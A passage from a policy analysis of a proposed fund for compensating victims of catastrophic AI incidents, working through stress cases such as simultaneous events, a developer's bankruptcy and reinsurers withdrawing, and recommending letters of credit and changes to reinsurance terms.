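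**Two $1 billion events.** The developers responsible pay $100 million each. The fund owes the remaining $1.8 billion but has only $1 billion. If it pays the victims of the earlier event in full, the later victims get 20 cents on the dollar. The first year's levy would raise that to 82 cents. Reinsurers owe nothing because neither event alone cost more than $1 billion.

Reinsurers should start paying when the fund's total catastrophe payments for the year exceed $900 million, instead of measuring each event separately. They would then owe $900 million in this case, and everyone would be paid. If events are independent, the chance of two this size in the same year is about one in 5,000 if α is 1 and one in 330 if α is 0.7. But they may not be independent, because criminals copy attacks that work. Several smaller events could also add up to $900 million, so reinsurers would charge more for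 this cover.

Yearly totals would also prevent disputes with reinsurers over whether a defect that spread through several apps counts as one event.

If the responsible developer goes bankrupt before paying its first $100 million or its $2.4 billion retrospective premium, the other four developers still pay their maximum of $2.4 billion each. Victims receive $12.5 billion for $15 billion in damage, or 83 cents on the dollar. The state doesn't cover the shortfall because it pays only for damage above $15 billion.

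A $2.5 billion bill looks small compared with the leading developers' resources. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's filing to go public, Mowshowitz (2026) finds that Anthropic has about $131 billion on hand and had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year. Mowshowitz attributes the company's reported loss of about $80 billion in that period to an accounting revaluation of notes, so a regulator checking whether a developer could pay should look at its cash instead of its net income. OpenAI is in a weaker position. Landymore reports that it had an operating loss of $13.5 billion in the latest quarter, or about $2.5 billion every 17 days, and has had difficulty closing a $20 billion funding round.

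But Anthropic also has $900.9 billion of purchase and lease commitments, nearly all for computing, and EconoTimes reports that it expects to incur $451.6 billion of this by the end of 2030. That averages about $108 billion a year, more than its current run rate. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that the company has also given uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover other parties' losses without limit. If customers left after a disaster, the fund would compete with suppliers and indemnified customers for the same money.

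So the law should require each developer to provide a letter of credit for the full $2.5 billion, rather than just a statement that it could pay. This would close the whole gap and, at a fee of 1 percent, cost each developer $25 million a year. The state could also promise that its layer will begin wherever private money runs out, but developers would then have less reason to provide good financial security. It would be safer to limit that promise to cases where a bank fails to honor its letter.

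A bankruptcy could also reduce the revenue subject to the levy. If the failed developer had $50 billion of the $131 billion in revenue and its customers stopped buying AI services, the rate needed for the most expensive column would rise from 1.05 to 1.7 percent. If those customers moved to another taxed developer, the rate would hardly change.

**Reinsurers withdraw.** Suppose an AI disaster in another country frightens reinsurers and bond investors into refusing to renew. A $3 billion event then strikes. The developer and the fund pay the first $1 billion, nobody pays the next $2 billion, and victims get 33 cents on the dollar. Retrospective premiums don't help, because they cover only losses above $3 billion.

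Anthropic's filing makes such a refusal plausible. The company told investors that its policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). It added that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity or expertise for a severe AI incident (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*). Companies going public tend to list every risk they can think of, so this is weak evidence of how likely a refusal is. But Anthropic's insurance has already failed to fully cover a smaller loss, a $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

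The simplest change is to let retrospective premiums begin wherever reinsurance stops. Each developer's maximum would rise from $2.4 billion to $2.8 billion, and the larger letters of credit would together cost the five developers $20 million a year. The fund could also buy bonds that mature in different years, so that a refusal in any one year would remove only part of the cover. Trout and colleagues think the risk of many AI losses from one cause is still low or manageable through exclusions but will grow quickly. That is a reason to sign long contracts early.

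A legislature that trusted the letters of credit could reasonably do without the reinsurance. Reinsurers and bondholders charge $160 million a year to cover the layer from $1 billion to $3 billion. Developers could cover it themselves for about $42 million a year if α is 1, or about $124 million if α is 0.7, counting the letters of credit and the expected losses. Reinsurance does, however, bring in money from outside the AI industry.

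A single disaster could also cause all three failures. A $15 billion event could bankrupt its developer, scare off reinsurers and use up every letter of credit, leaving the fund with $100 million and whatever the levy brought in. The four surviving developers would need new letters when banks were least willing to issue them. The law should set a deadline for replacing the letters, perhaps a year, and let the state cover the empty layers for a fee until then.
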